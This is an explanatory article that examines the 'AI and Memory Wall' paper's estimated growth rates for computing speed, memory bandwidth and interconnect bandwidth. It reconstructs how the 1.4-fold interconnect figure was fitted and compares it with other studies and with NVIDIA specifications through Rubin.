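# The "AI and Memory Wall" estimate of how fast interconnect bandwidth grows relative to computing speed

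## What the paper claims and what its three growth rates measure

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the peak computing speed of server hardware tripled every two years over a 20-year period. Every two years, main memory bandwidth grew an estimated 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of interconnect, the links between chips, grew 1.4-fold. If these rates are right, the ratio of a server's arithmetic speed to its interconnect bandwidth rose about 2,000-fold over the 20 years.

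*AI and Memory Wall* (2024) has six authors, all at the University of California, Berkeley: Amir Gholami, Zhewei Yao, Sehoon Kim, Coleman Hooper, Michael Mahoney and Kurt Keutzer. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 21 March 2024, with the same three rates in the abstract. The magazine IEEE Micro published it online on 25 March and on pages 33 to 39 of its May-June 2024 issue (volume 44, number 3). The first version was a blog post published by Berkeley's RISELab on 29 March 2021, and the authors' own citation for it lists all of them except Hooper. References to "AI and Memory Wall" may therefore be dated 2021 or 2024.

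### The quantities, on one server

The DGX H100, a server from the chip maker NVIDIA, can illustrate the terms. It has eight H100 GPUs, which do the AI arithmetic, and two ordinary Intel processors that act as their host.

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the rate at which a chip does arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues write FLOPS for this rate and FLOPs, with a small s, for the number of operations a task needs. "Peak" means the maximum on the specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. For the H100, NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rate for networks with a suitable pattern of zeros. Without it, the peak is about 990 trillion.

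Peak FLOP/s depends on the number format, or precision, which is the count of bits that store each number. Chips work faster on shorter formats, and the H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. At 64 bits, NVIDIA (2022) gives preliminary figures of 30 trillion on the chip's general arithmetic units and 60 trillion on its Tensor Cores, the units built for multiplying matrices. Growth over time also depends on the format. For Rubin, a successor in production in 2026, NVIDIA gives preliminary peaks of 33 trillion at 64 bits, 4,000 trillion at 16 and 17,500 trillion at 8. From the H100 to Rubin, peak FLOP/s grew almost ninefold at 8 bits and fourfold at 16, but at 64 bits it barely moved from the 30 trillion of the H100's general arithmetic units. Anyone who fits a growth rate to peak FLOP/s has to choose one format or mix several.

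DRAM bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from or write to its main memory. On AI chips that memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second.

Interconnect bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between a chip and other chips or its host. The H100 has two such links. PCIe, the standard link between a host computer and its devices, carries 128 gigabytes per second. NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between its GPUs, carries 900. Both figures are totals for the two directions, so PCIe carries 64 gigabytes per second each way.

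A link consists of lanes, each a single serial channel, and a device's total bandwidth is the rate per lane times the number of lanes. The H100's PCIe connection has 16 lanes. Its NVLink connection has 18 links with two lanes each way, or 36 lanes each way in total, and each lane carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. The A100, the previous generation, had 12 links with four lanes each way, and each lane ran at half that speed. Between the two generations, the rate per lane therefore doubled, while the total per chip rose by only half, from 600 to 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions. Either increase could be reported as the growth in interconnect bandwidth.

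Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves from memory. Dividing the H100's peak 16-bit computing speed by its memory bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte, the intensity a program needs to keep the arithmetic units busy. Dividing by the bandwidth of NVLink instead gives about 1,100 operations per byte, and dividing by that of PCIe gives about 7,700.

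### Where the memory wall comes from

The memory wall is the point at which moving data, not arithmetic, limits how fast a program runs. The worry is much older than modern AI. John Ousterhout (1990), in *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?*, ran eight benchmarks on ten machines and found that the faster processors did operating-system work more slowly than expected from their raw speed. One benchmark copied large blocks of memory. For each million instructions per second of processor speed, the older CISC machines copied about 3 megabytes per second, while all but one of the newer RISC machines, whose simpler instructions run faster, copied 1 megabyte per second or less.

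Gholami and colleagues quote Ousterhout's warning that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. They omit his next sentence, in which he attributed part of the gap to the move from CISC to RISC, a one-time change. The omission makes his benchmarks look more like evidence of a steady trend than they were, though it does not reverse his meaning, since he went on to predict that memory would keep falling behind.

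The name came five years later. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the average time a processor waits for a piece of data:

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Here t_c is the access time of the cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor), t_m is that of DRAM, and p is the probability that the data is already in the cache. If processors and caches speed up faster than DRAM, t_m grows when measured in processor cycles. Eventually, even a tiny share of cache misses accounts for most of the average access time.

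Gholami and colleagues retell this with an example in which 80% of the data is in the cache and 20% has to come from DRAM. If a calculation needs 100 pieces of data and the chip can process one per cycle, the arithmetic takes 100 cycles. If each of the 20 fetches from DRAM takes 5 cycles, fetching also takes 100 cycles, and a chip that fetches and computes at the same time finishes both together. If each fetch takes 10 cycles, the job takes 200 cycles, and doubling the speed of the arithmetic units doesn't shorten it, because they were already waiting for data. Fetching therefore limits the chip's speed when each fetch takes more than 5 cycles, which is one divided by the share of data that comes from DRAM (1/0.20).

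Wulf and McKee's 1995 note also uses the figures 20% and 5, but with different meanings. Its 20% is the share of instructions that refer to memory, whether or not the data is in the cache. Because that is one instruction in five, the wall arrives when the average memory access takes longer than five instructions. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache misses at most 1% of the time. At that rate, a DRAM fetch would have to take about 400 cycles to bring the average to that point. The arithmetic in the 2024 example is sound, but it puts the wall at a DRAM fetch of only five cycles.

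Wulf and McKee assumed that processors were improving by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%, or 3.2-fold and 1.14-fold every two years. They projected that an average memory access would take 1.5 cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010. Their 1.14 describes latency, the time it takes to get one item from memory, while the 1.6 from Gholami and colleagues describes bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, so the two figures do not conflict. Latency has been harder to improve than bandwidth.

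Anton Ertl objected, in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, that the fixed miss rate is the flaw. The misses that even a perfect cache cannot avoid depend on how much memory a program touches, and hardly at all on how many instructions it runs. A long calculation on a modest amount of data therefore makes fewer and fewer of them per instruction. Designers can also cut misses by fetching longer blocks at a time, and programmers can reorder their work so as to reuse what the cache holds. Ertl accepts that the gap between processors and memory was widening, and that some programs hit the wall. His target is the step from diverging rates to a wall for every program, and the same step deserves a hard look in the 2024 paper. (Wulf and McKee had themselves written that their prediction was "probably wrong too".)

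The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a memory wall, finding that peak 16-bit computing speed grew about sevenfold from NVIDIA's A100 to its later B200, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold.

### Converting the rates

A two-year growth factor g becomes g^(T/2) over T years. The yearly factor is the square root of g, and the doubling time in years is 2 × ln 2 / ln g. For the three published rates this gives:

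| Quantity | Every two years | Per year | Doubling time | Over 20 years | Total in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0-fold | 73% | 1.3 years | 59,000-fold | 60,000-fold |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6-fold | 26% | 2.9 years | 110-fold | 100-fold |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4-fold | 18% | 4.1 years | 29-fold | 30-fold |

Each total is its rate compounded ten times and rounded to one significant digit, so the totals are probably the same estimates in another form and should not count as a second piece of evidence.

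The ratio of FLOP/s to interconnect bandwidth grows by 3.0/1.4, or 2.14-fold, every two years, which is about 46% a year and 2,000-fold over 20 years. The ratio of FLOP/s to DRAM bandwidth grows 1.9-fold every two years and a little over 500-fold over 20. The paper is mostly about computing speed outgrowing both kinds of bandwidth. The gap between DRAM and interconnect bandwidth grows much more slowly, by a factor of not quite four over the same 20 years.

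Rounding in the published rates has a large effect on the 20-year totals. A published 1.4 could stand for anything from 1.35 to 1.45, and over 20 years those compound to 20-fold and 41-fold. The 3.0 is affected less, with 2.95 compounding to about 50,000-fold and 3.05 to about 70,000-fold. Combining the extremes, the 2,000-fold gap between computing and interconnect could be anything from 1,200-fold to 3,500-fold, before any doubt about the data or the fit. The two-year factors are safer to quote than the 20-year totals, and saying that the gap "roughly doubles every two years" is about as precise as the published digits allow.

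### How the argument runs

Gholami and colleagues begin their argument with the diverging growth rates, which they obtained by regression on the hardware in their chart. Large language models then outgrew the memory of a single chip, whose capacity in gigabytes only doubled every two years. Developers can spread a model over many chips, but the chips then have to exchange data over links that are slower than the memory inside each one. The 1.4 figure is relevant to this exchange because it is the growth rate of interconnect bandwidth.

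Memory bandwidth still limits a model that fits on one chip. Tensor Cores finish many operations in a few cycles and then need new data, which has to come from DRAM through the caches and registers. The relevant growth rate is therefore the 1.6 for DRAM bandwidth, not the interconnect rate. As evidence, the authors time three language models on an Intel processor. The one that generates text word by word runs slowest because it moves far more data per operation.

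The paper uses "memory wall" broadly to cover memory capacity, latency and bandwidth, and it counts traffic between chips as memory transfer. Most of the argument, and all of the timing experiment, concerns memory rather than interconnect. The strength of the conclusion also varies within the paper. According to the abstract, the disparity has already made memory "the primary bottleneck in AI applications", but according to the closing section, memory "will soon become" the main limit on serving large models.

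"AI and Memory Wall" then calls for redesigning models, training methods and chips. Training could store fewer intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which the paper reports can cut memory use up to fivefold with 20% more computing. Developers could shrink finished models by storing their numbers in 4 bits or removing redundant parts, or could build small models from the start. Chip designers could trade some peak FLOP/s for better caches and larger memory. Several of these proposals would help whether the true interconnect rate is 1.4 or 1.8, because they reduce the amount of data to move.

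### Two figures that are not about hardware

The paper also contains two much larger growth rates, which readers mix up with the three above. Gholami and colleagues estimate that, every two years between 2018 and 2022, the computing needed to train leading Transformer models (the design behind today's language models) grew 750-fold and the number of parameters in those models grew 410-fold. These two rates describe what developers demanded over four years, while the three hardware rates describe what chips could supply over 20 years.

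Growth of 750-fold every two years compounds to more than 500,000-fold over those four years, while a 3.0-fold rate makes a chip only nine times faster. Better chips could meet only a tiny fraction of the demand, so developers had to use many more chips for longer, and the links between them came to matter. The 750-fold rate doesn't measure how fast interconnect fell behind. It is also less settled than the hardware rates, since NVIDIA's 2022 figure for the growth of Transformer models was 275-fold every two years, over five years.

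Data Science Central's *Some takeways after MEMCON 2024* mixes up the paper's figures in its account of a talk by a Microsoft manager. According to the article, the size of language models grew 750-fold in the two years to 2023, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect 1.4-fold "over the same period". In the paper, 750 is the figure for training compute, and the figure for model size is 410. The 1.6 and 1.4 are averages over two decades, not measurements of growth in those two years.

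## How the rates were fitted and whether they can be reproduced

All three growth rates come from one chart in *AI and Memory Wall*, which has 22 labelled points between 1996 and 2023 on a logarithmic vertical scale. Gholami and colleagues fitted a separate line to each of computing speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. The paper does not list the values behind the points, so readers cannot reproduce the fits exactly from it alone. But the specifications of all six plotted interconnects are public, so a reader can rebuild that fit and see which choices lead to a rate of 1.4.

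### The points in the chart

The computing series has ten points. The first three are general-purpose processors: the R10000 (1996), which Silicon Graphics put in its workstations and servers, and Intel's Pentium II Xeon (1998) and Itanium 2 (2002). The next two are NVIDIA GPUs, the GTX 580 (2010) for gaming and the K40 (2013) for data centres. The sixth, KNL, is Intel's Knights Landing (2016), a supercomputer processor with dozens of small cores. The last four are AI chips: Google's TPUv3 (2018) and TPUv4 (2021), and NVIDIA's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022).

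Gholami and colleagues call the series "server hardware", but the GTX 580 is not a server chip. The series also moves from general-purpose processors to specialised accelerators, so the 3.0 rate reflects changes in chip type and number format as well as speed gains within one type of chip.

The memory series has six points: GDDR3, GDDR4 and GDDR5, which are successive standards for graphics-card DRAM, and HBM, HBM2 and HBM2E, which are generations of stacked memory. None is the ordinary memory that an Itanium 2 server would have used. The series also ends one generation before the computing series. The main version of the H100 has HBM3, which NVIDIA says gives nearly twice the bandwidth of the previous generation. That is faster than the published rate of 1.6-fold in two years, so adding HBM3 might have raised the rate a little.

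The interconnect series also has six points: PCIe 1.0a, 2.0, 3.0 and 5.0, and NVLink 1.0 and 4.0. It omits PCIe 4.0, NVLink 2.0 and NVLink 3.0. It also omits ICI, the link between Google's TPUs, although the computing series includes two TPUs.

### The regression

Gholami and colleagues computed all their rates "by solving a linear regression to fit the data shown in each graph". They describe the method only in that one sentence, in a footnote.

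A straight line yields a growth factor if it runs through logarithms. Suppose a quantity y starts at y₀ and multiplies by g every two years. After t years,

y = y₀ × g^(t/2), and therefore ln y = ln y₀ + (t/2) × ln g.

If y grows by a factor of g every two years, ln y plotted against time in years is a straight line with slope b = (ln g)/2, so g = e^(2b). A slope of 0.168 per year corresponds to a factor of 1.4 every two years. The footnote doesn't mention logarithms, but Gholami and colleagues must have used them or something equivalent, because a straight line through the raw values would add the same number of bytes per second every year and so would not have a constant growth factor.

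"AI and Memory Wall" also divides each chip's peak FLOP/s by that of the R10000, the system on which Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported how long it took to train LeNet-5, their 1998 network for reading handwritten digits. This doesn't change the 3.0, because dividing every value by the same number lowers every logarithm by the same amount, which shifts the line down without changing its slope. For the same reason, counting one direction of a link or both gives the same growth rate for bandwidth, provided that all the points follow the same rule.

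### What the paper and its repository do not give

The chart has no error bars, and the paper does not give the value, date or source of each point. A link has at least two plausible dates, the year of its specification and the year of the first chip to use it, which can be several years apart. The paper also omits the number format for each computing speed point.

The most serious gap is that Gholami and colleagues do not state whether each interconnect data point is the bandwidth of one lane, one link or a whole device. The unit is also unclear for memory, but it is easier to guess. HBM runs each wire more slowly than GDDR5 and gets its bandwidth from having far more wires. Per-wire rates would therefore fall from GDDR5 to HBM, so the memory figure of 1.6 probably describes whole chips, stacks or devices.

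*AI and Memory Wall* has a public GitHub repository, whose front page describes it as the data used for the paper. The tables there cover 15 language and recommendation models, eight vision models, and a breakdown of the memory that eight models need in training. They support the paper's 750-fold and 410-fold rates, but not its three hardware rates. The authors created the repository in March 2021 and last changed it on 23 March 2024, two days after posting the paper. At 4.23 megabytes, the repository is much larger than its tables, so its other files are the first place to look for the hardware data, though images could account for the size. If the data is not there, the authors would have to supply it.

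Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) documents the same kind of estimate more fully. Epoch AI published its dataset of 47 AI chips and gave a range for each growth rate by bootstrapping, which here meant refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data. It defined interconnect bandwidth as each chip's total bandwidth over its fastest type of link. It had this figure for 45 chips but declined to give a growth rate.

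### Rebuilding the interconnect rate

The calculation below is reconstructed from published specifications and is not the paper's own. It dates each PCIe generation by its specification and each NVLink generation by the first NVIDIA chip to use it. It assumes every PCIe device has 16 lanes, the usual number for a GPU.

| Link | Year | Signalling rate per lane (Gbit/s) | Natural log of that rate | Lanes per device, each way | Bandwidth per device, each way (GB/s) |
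|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 1.0a | 2003 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 16 | 4 |
| PCIe 2.0 | 2007 | 5 | 1.61 | 16 | 8 |
| PCIe 3.0 | 2010 | 8 | 2.08 | 16 | 15.8 |
| NVLink 1.0 | 2016 | 20 | 3.00 | 32 | 80 |
| PCIe 5.0 | 2019 | 32 | 3.47 | 16 | 63 |
| NVLink 4.0 | 2022 | 100 | 4.61 | 36 | 450 |

For the signalling rate per lane, the average year of the six links is 2012.83 and the average logarithm of the rate is 2.61. Multiplying each link's distance from the average year by its distance from the average logarithm, and adding up the six products, gives 48.8. The squared distances from the average year add up to 270.8. The slope of the best-fitting line is therefore 48.8/270.8, or 0.180 per year, and the two-year factor is e^(2 × 0.180), or 1.43, which rounds to the published 1.4.

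Applying the same steps to the last column of the table gives a slope of 0.228 and a factor of 1.58. "Bandwidth" could also mean the usable data rate per lane, which excludes bits sent only to keep the link working. PCIe 1.0 and 2.0 send ten bits for every eight bits of data, while PCIe 3.0 and 5.0 send 130 for every 128, so the usable data rate grew faster than the signalling rate. Or it could mean the bandwidth of a single link, either a 16-lane PCIe connection or one of the several NVLinks on a chip.

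| What the six points measure | Every two years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One link, each way | 1.26-fold | 10-fold |
| Signalling rate per lane | 1.43-fold | 37-fold |
| Usable data rate per lane | 1.47-fold | 47-fold |
| Whole device, each way | 1.58-fold | 96-fold |

Of these four, only the signalling rate per lane rounds to 1.4. The chart's labels also fit this reading, since they name link standards rather than devices, and so does the caption, which refers to "different generations of interconnections". But this evidence is circumstantial, because small changes to the inputs can also bring other readings near 1.4, and "AI and Memory Wall" may have used different dates or values.

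The NVLink 4.0 point shows how easily the inputs can vary. NVIDIA gives its rate as 100 Gbit/s per lane, sent as 50 billion two-bit symbols per second. The PCIe generations in the chart send one bit per symbol, and engineers usually quote their speed in transfers per second, so someone compiling a table of transfer rates could enter 50 for NVLink 4.0 instead of 100. The fit would then give 1.37. The manual for one of NVIDIA's switches lists a raw bandwidth of 26.5625 GB/s for a two-lane link, or 106.25 Gbit/s per lane. The fit gives 1.44 with that value, and the results for all three values round to 1.4.

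Mixing one-way and two-way bandwidth figures distorts the fitted rate more. NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100's NVLink, 900 GB/s, is the total for both directions, while tables of PCIe speeds usually list the speed in one direction. Combining the two kinds of figure in a per-device series would give a fitted rate of 1.68.

If 1.4 is a rate per lane, it is a poor match for the 3.0 given for computing speed, which describes whole chips. Designers can also add lanes, and the per-device rate of 1.58 includes those additions. At that rate, computing speed outgrew interconnect bandwidth about 600-fold over 20 years, not 2,000-fold. Interconnect still fell far behind computing speed, but its growth rate is almost the same as the 1.6 for memory, so the paper's ranking of interconnect below memory disappears.

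The fitted rates are also uncertain, because there are only six points and they scatter around the line. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 1.55 for the signalling rate per lane and from 1.34 to 1.85 for the whole device. Over 20 years, the per-lane interval alone corresponds to growth of anywhere from 16-fold to 82-fold, so six points are too few to determine the underlying rate to one decimal place. The overlap between the intervals doesn't make it more likely that the published rate was fitted to per-device bandwidth, because the same regression on the same data always gives the same answer.

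### Which links belong in the series

Points at either end of a regression have the most influence, and here the last point is a link of a different type from the first. Changing the selection gives these two-year factors:

| Links included | Signalling rate per lane | Whole device |
|---|---|---|
| The six in the chart | 1.43 | 1.58 |
| The six without NVLink 4.0 | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| The six without PCIe 5.0 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
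| The chart's four PCIe generations | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| All PCIe generations from 1.0 to 6.0 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| All NVLink generations from 1.0 to 4.0 | 1.69 | 1.72 |

The results change less when any of the other four points is left out, ranging from 1.43 to 1.45 per lane and from 1.57 to 1.62 per device. The last row adds NVLink 2.0 (2017) and 3.0 (2020), which carried 150 and 300 GB/s per device in each direction. That row covers only six years and one company's products, so it is weaker evidence of a long-run trend than the PCIe rows.

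PCIe alone grew about 1.4-fold every two years on either measure, because its devices kept the same 16 lanes throughout. Fitting only PCIe could therefore also produce the published figure, without assuming that the rate is per lane. But according to the footnote, the regression used the data shown in the graph, which includes NVLink.

The fitted rates also depend on how PCIe generations are dated. The PCIe 5.0 specification came out in 2019, but NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs first used it in 2022, with the H100. Moving that point to 2022 lowers the six-link rates to 1.38 per lane and 1.50 per device. Epoch AI, which dates bandwidth by the chips that had it, found that the PCIe bandwidth of AI hardware rose from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, counting both directions. Growth between those endpoints was only 1.26-fold every two years.

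PCIe connects a GPU to its host, while NVLink connects GPUs to each other. In 2016, NVIDIA's P100, the first chip with NVLink, offered about 16 GB/s each way over PCIe 3.0 and 80 GB/s over NVLink. A series that switches from PCIe to NVLink therefore gains a factor of five with no time passing, and a regression counts that jump as growth. If the fit instead assumes that both types improve at the same rate, with NVLink faster by a constant factor, the per-device factor for the chart's six links drops from 1.58 to 1.45.

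There is still a reasonable case for joining PCIe and NVLink in one series. Before 2016, data passing between two NVIDIA GPUs in a server normally went over PCIe, so a history of the fastest route between chips has to start with PCIe and switch to NVLink when it arrives. This is close to Epoch AI's rule of taking the fastest link on each chip. The chart in *AI and Memory Wall* does not follow that rule, because it returns to PCIe in 2019, when NVLink 2.0 already offered more than twice the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0. A series that did follow it would run through PCIe 1.0a, 2.0 and 3.0 and then all four generations of NVLink. In that series, bandwidth per device grew 1.69-fold every two years.

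Servers also had links between processors before PCIe existed. The Origin 2000, a 1996 Silicon Graphics server built on the R10000, used one rated at 0.8 GB/s. Between that link and the H100's NVLink, bandwidth grew 1.6- or 1.7-fold every two years, depending on whether the older figure counts one direction or both. This comparison uses only two data points, but it starts with the same processor as the chart's computing series.

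The published rate of 1.4 therefore describes the host link better than the fastest path between chips. The host link still matters for large AI systems because, as Epoch AI points out, data sent to another server over Ethernet or InfiniBand, the usual networks between servers, passes through PCIe to reach the network hardware. But the paper's argument is about traffic between the chips that share a model. Inside a server like the DGX H100, that traffic runs over NVLink, and 1.4 is probably too low for NVLink.

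## How the estimate compares with other measurements

*AI and Memory Wall* compares a 1.4-fold growth rate for interconnect bandwidth with a 3.0-fold rate for computing speed, so the computing rate needs checking too.

### Number formats

Makers rated the early processors in the chart on 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, but they rate today's AI chips on 16-bit or shorter ones. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same towards FLOP/s as one on 64-bit numbers, although it is much easier to do. Bandwidth is measured in bytes throughout, so the move to shorter numbers raises the computing line but not the two bandwidth lines. This objection comes from comparing the chart with other measurements, not from a published critique. *AI and Memory Wall* itself credits the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability, but it does so in a passage on training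 methods, not where it discusses the growth rates.

Comparing the two ends of the series gives a rough idea of how much number precision affects the growth rate. A 195 MHz R10000 could do two 64-bit operations per cycle, or 0.39 billion per second. The H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which implies 3.1-fold growth every two years between 1996 and 2022. At 64 bits, the H100 can do only 30 to 60 trillion, which reduces the growth to between 2.4- and 2.5-fold every two years.

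In its 2023 study of 47 AI chips, Epoch AI kept the number format fixed when it measured growth in computing speed. Peak speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years (about 1.8-fold every two years), while memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years (1.4-fold every two years). Epoch AI treated the move to 16-bit Tensor Cores as a separate gain of roughly tenfold on top of the trend. Compared with 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, speed was on average about 8 times as high at 16 bits and 13 times as high for 8-bit integers, but on the H100 it was 15 and 30 times as high.

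Epoch AI's latest update, which includes chips released as recently as October 2025, puts growth in 16-bit performance at 36% a year, or 1.85-fold every two years, and finds a similar trend at 32 bits. Newer hardware has therefore hardly changed the growth rate within a fixed number format. Spreading the tenfold gain over 20 years would raise the two-year growth factor from 1.8 to about 2.3. Most of the remaining gap between 2.3 and 3.0 probably comes from the chart's switch from general-purpose processors to GPUs. Epoch AI's dataset covers only AI chips, so it does not include that switch.

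The bandwidth side can be corrected for the same change by counting numbers moved instead of bytes. Suppose that the numbers shrank from 64 to 16 bits over the 26 years from the R10000 to the H100. Each byte then carries four times as many numbers at the end as at the start. Over 13 two-year periods, that adds a factor of

4^(1/13) = 1.11 every two years, and 1.4 × 1.11 = 1.56.

Measured in numbers per second, interconnect bandwidth therefore grew about 1.6-fold every two years, and memory bandwidth about 1.8-fold. The gap between computing speed and interconnect bandwidth widens 1.9-fold every two years instead of 2.1-fold, which reduces the total over 20 years from about 2,000-fold to about 700-fold. If the numbers started at 32 bits, the corrected interconnect rate is 1.5-fold every two years. The correction also assumes that the data travels in the short format, so it is smaller for a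 program that multiplies 16-bit numbers but sends 32-bit sums to other chips.

AI developers use the shorter formats, so the extra operations are useful to them, and a rate fixed at 64 bits would describe weather simulation better than language models. The faster FLOP/s trend is therefore real for AI, which is a sound reason not to replace 3.0 with Epoch AI's 1.8. It does not justify comparing 3.0 with an uncorrected 1.4, because shorter numbers also leave developers with fewer bytes to send.

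The correction cancels only part of the gain from new formats. Halving the length of a number usually doubles a chip's speed and also halves the bytes to be moved, so the balance between computing speed and bandwidth stays the same. This cancels a factor of two in the tenfold speed gain that Epoch AI reports for going from 32 to 16 bits. The remaining factor of five comes largely from Tensor Cores and related changes in chip design, and it widens the gap between computing speed and bandwidth in any unit.

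### Rival estimates

The closest match to the "AI and Memory Wall" estimate that interconnect bandwidth grows 1.4-fold every two years comes from supercomputing. McCalpin (2021), in *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, estimated that peak FLOP/s per socket (one packaged processor) rose 50 to 60% a year, memory bandwidth about 23% and interconnect bandwidth about 20%. Over two years, peak FLOP/s would grow 2.25- to 2.56-fold, memory bandwidth 1.5-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.44-fold. The gap between computing speed and interconnect bandwidth would widen by 25 to 33% a year, compared with 46% in "AI and Memory Wall". At McCalpin's rates, it would widen roughly 90- to 300-fold over 20 years.

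McCalpin's interconnect is the network that joins the machines of a supercomputer, not PCIe or NVLink, so the agreement on 1.4 comes from separate measurements. He also explains why growth is slow, which may be more useful than the figure. The speed of each pin on a chip improves by about 20% a year, and designers are reluctant to add pins. A switch chip has a limited number of pins, so wider connections mean fewer ports, and running several links in parallel means buying more switches. If the width stays fixed, total bandwidth can grow only as fast as the speed of each pin. That fits the reconstruction of the 1.4 as a rate per lane.

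The fullest recent study of computing and memory in AI chips alone is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026). They collected specifications for 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each property. Performance doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits, every 1.67 years at 32 bits, and every 2.05 to 3.79 years at 64 bits, depending on how many 64-bit units the chips had. Memory bandwidth doubled roughly every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which is about 1.5-fold growth every two years. They did not include interconnect trends.

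Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance grows 2.6-fold every two years, far above Epoch AI's 1.85, mostly because of what they include in the trend. They count Tensor Cores as part of a chip's 16-bit performance from their introduction in 2017. They also use 32-bit figures for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so their growth rate includes the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit as well. Their rate is a fair account of the past improvement that buyers of AI chips got. Epoch AI treats Tensor Cores separately, which is safer for forecasting because NVIDIA can introduce them only once.

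When Del Sozzo and colleagues kept only the top GPU of each year, the 16-bit rate rose to 69% a year, or 2.8-fold every two years. That is the closest any of these studies comes to 3.0, and the chart in "AI and Memory Wall" also consists mostly of leading chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of NVIDIA's progress, because it mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of growth. The same objection could be made to the series in "AI and Memory Wall", which runs from 64 bits to 16.

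The most recent estimate of the gap is much smaller. In *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, Prasanna (2026) found that 16-bit computing speed grew 48% a year between the A100 and the B200, while network capacity grew 25 to 32%, so the gap widened by 12 to 19% a year. Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator that stands to gain if customers believe they need more bandwidth. This is not a strong reason to distrust the figure, because that interest would favour a large gap and his estimate is the smallest of the three.

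Prasanna's dates matter more. He counts five years between the two chips, from 2020 to 2025, but Epoch AI dates the B200 to its announcement in March 2024. Over that shorter interval, the same specifications imply growth of about 67% a year. With his network rates unchanged, the gap would widen by 27 to 34% a year, almost exactly McCalpin's range, though two chips are too few to settle the matter.

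All the rates below are two-year growth factors.

| Source | Hardware and period | Peak FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Memory Wall* | Processors, GPUs and TPUs, 1996–2023 | 3.0 (mixed formats) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| McCalpin | Supercomputer processors and networks, to 2021 | 2.25–2.56 | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| Epoch AI | 47 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 1.8 (32-bit) | 1.4 | No rate given |
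| Epoch AI, update | AI chips, to 2025 | 1.85 (16-bit) | – | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.6 (16-bit), 2.3 (32-bit) | 1.5 | No rate given |
| Prasanna | A100 to B200, 2020–2025 | 2.2 (16-bit) | – | 1.6–1.7 (networks) |

All the sources show computing speed growing faster than bandwidth. Their figures for memory bandwidth are fairly close, at 1.4 to 1.6, but their figures for computing speed differ more, and the 3.0 in "AI and Memory Wall" is the highest. There is less evidence on interconnect than the table may suggest. Neither of the two large studies of AI chips includes a fitted growth rate for it, and the two other figures are for networks between machines, not the links inside a server.

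### Interconnect up to 2026

NVIDIA's specifications fill some of that hole. The totals in this table count both directions, and the lane figures count one.

| GPU | Year | NVLink bandwidth per GPU (GB/s) | Lanes each way | Rate per lane (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 160 | 32 | 20 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 48 | 25 |
| A100 | 2020 | 600 | 48 | 50 |
| H100 | 2022 | 900 | 36 | 100 |
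| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1,800 | 36 | 200 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3,000 | – | – |

Bandwidth per GPU grew 11-fold between 2016 and 2024, or 1.8-fold every two years. Extending the series to Rubin still gives 1.8, and a line fitted to the logarithms of all six values gives 1.74. The chart in "AI and Memory Wall" ends with the H100's generation of NVLink, and bandwidth has kept growing at the faster pace in the two chips since then.

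The Rubin figure has already changed once. NVIDIA announced 3,600 GB/s, which its table of NVLink generations lists as preliminary. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* at the end of October 2026 that the company had quietly edited the specifications. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVLink fell to 3,000 GB/s and memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, while computing speed stayed the same. The change lowers NVLink's growth since the H100 from a doubling every two years to 1.8-fold. Anyone adding a chip to the series before it ships should expect this sort of revision.

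Setting the current figures from NVIDIA for Rubin against those for the H100 brings back the question of format:

| Quantity per GPU | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 4,000 trillion | 2.0-fold |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,980 trillion | 17,500 trillion | 3.0-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4-fold |
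| NVLink bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | 1.8-fold |

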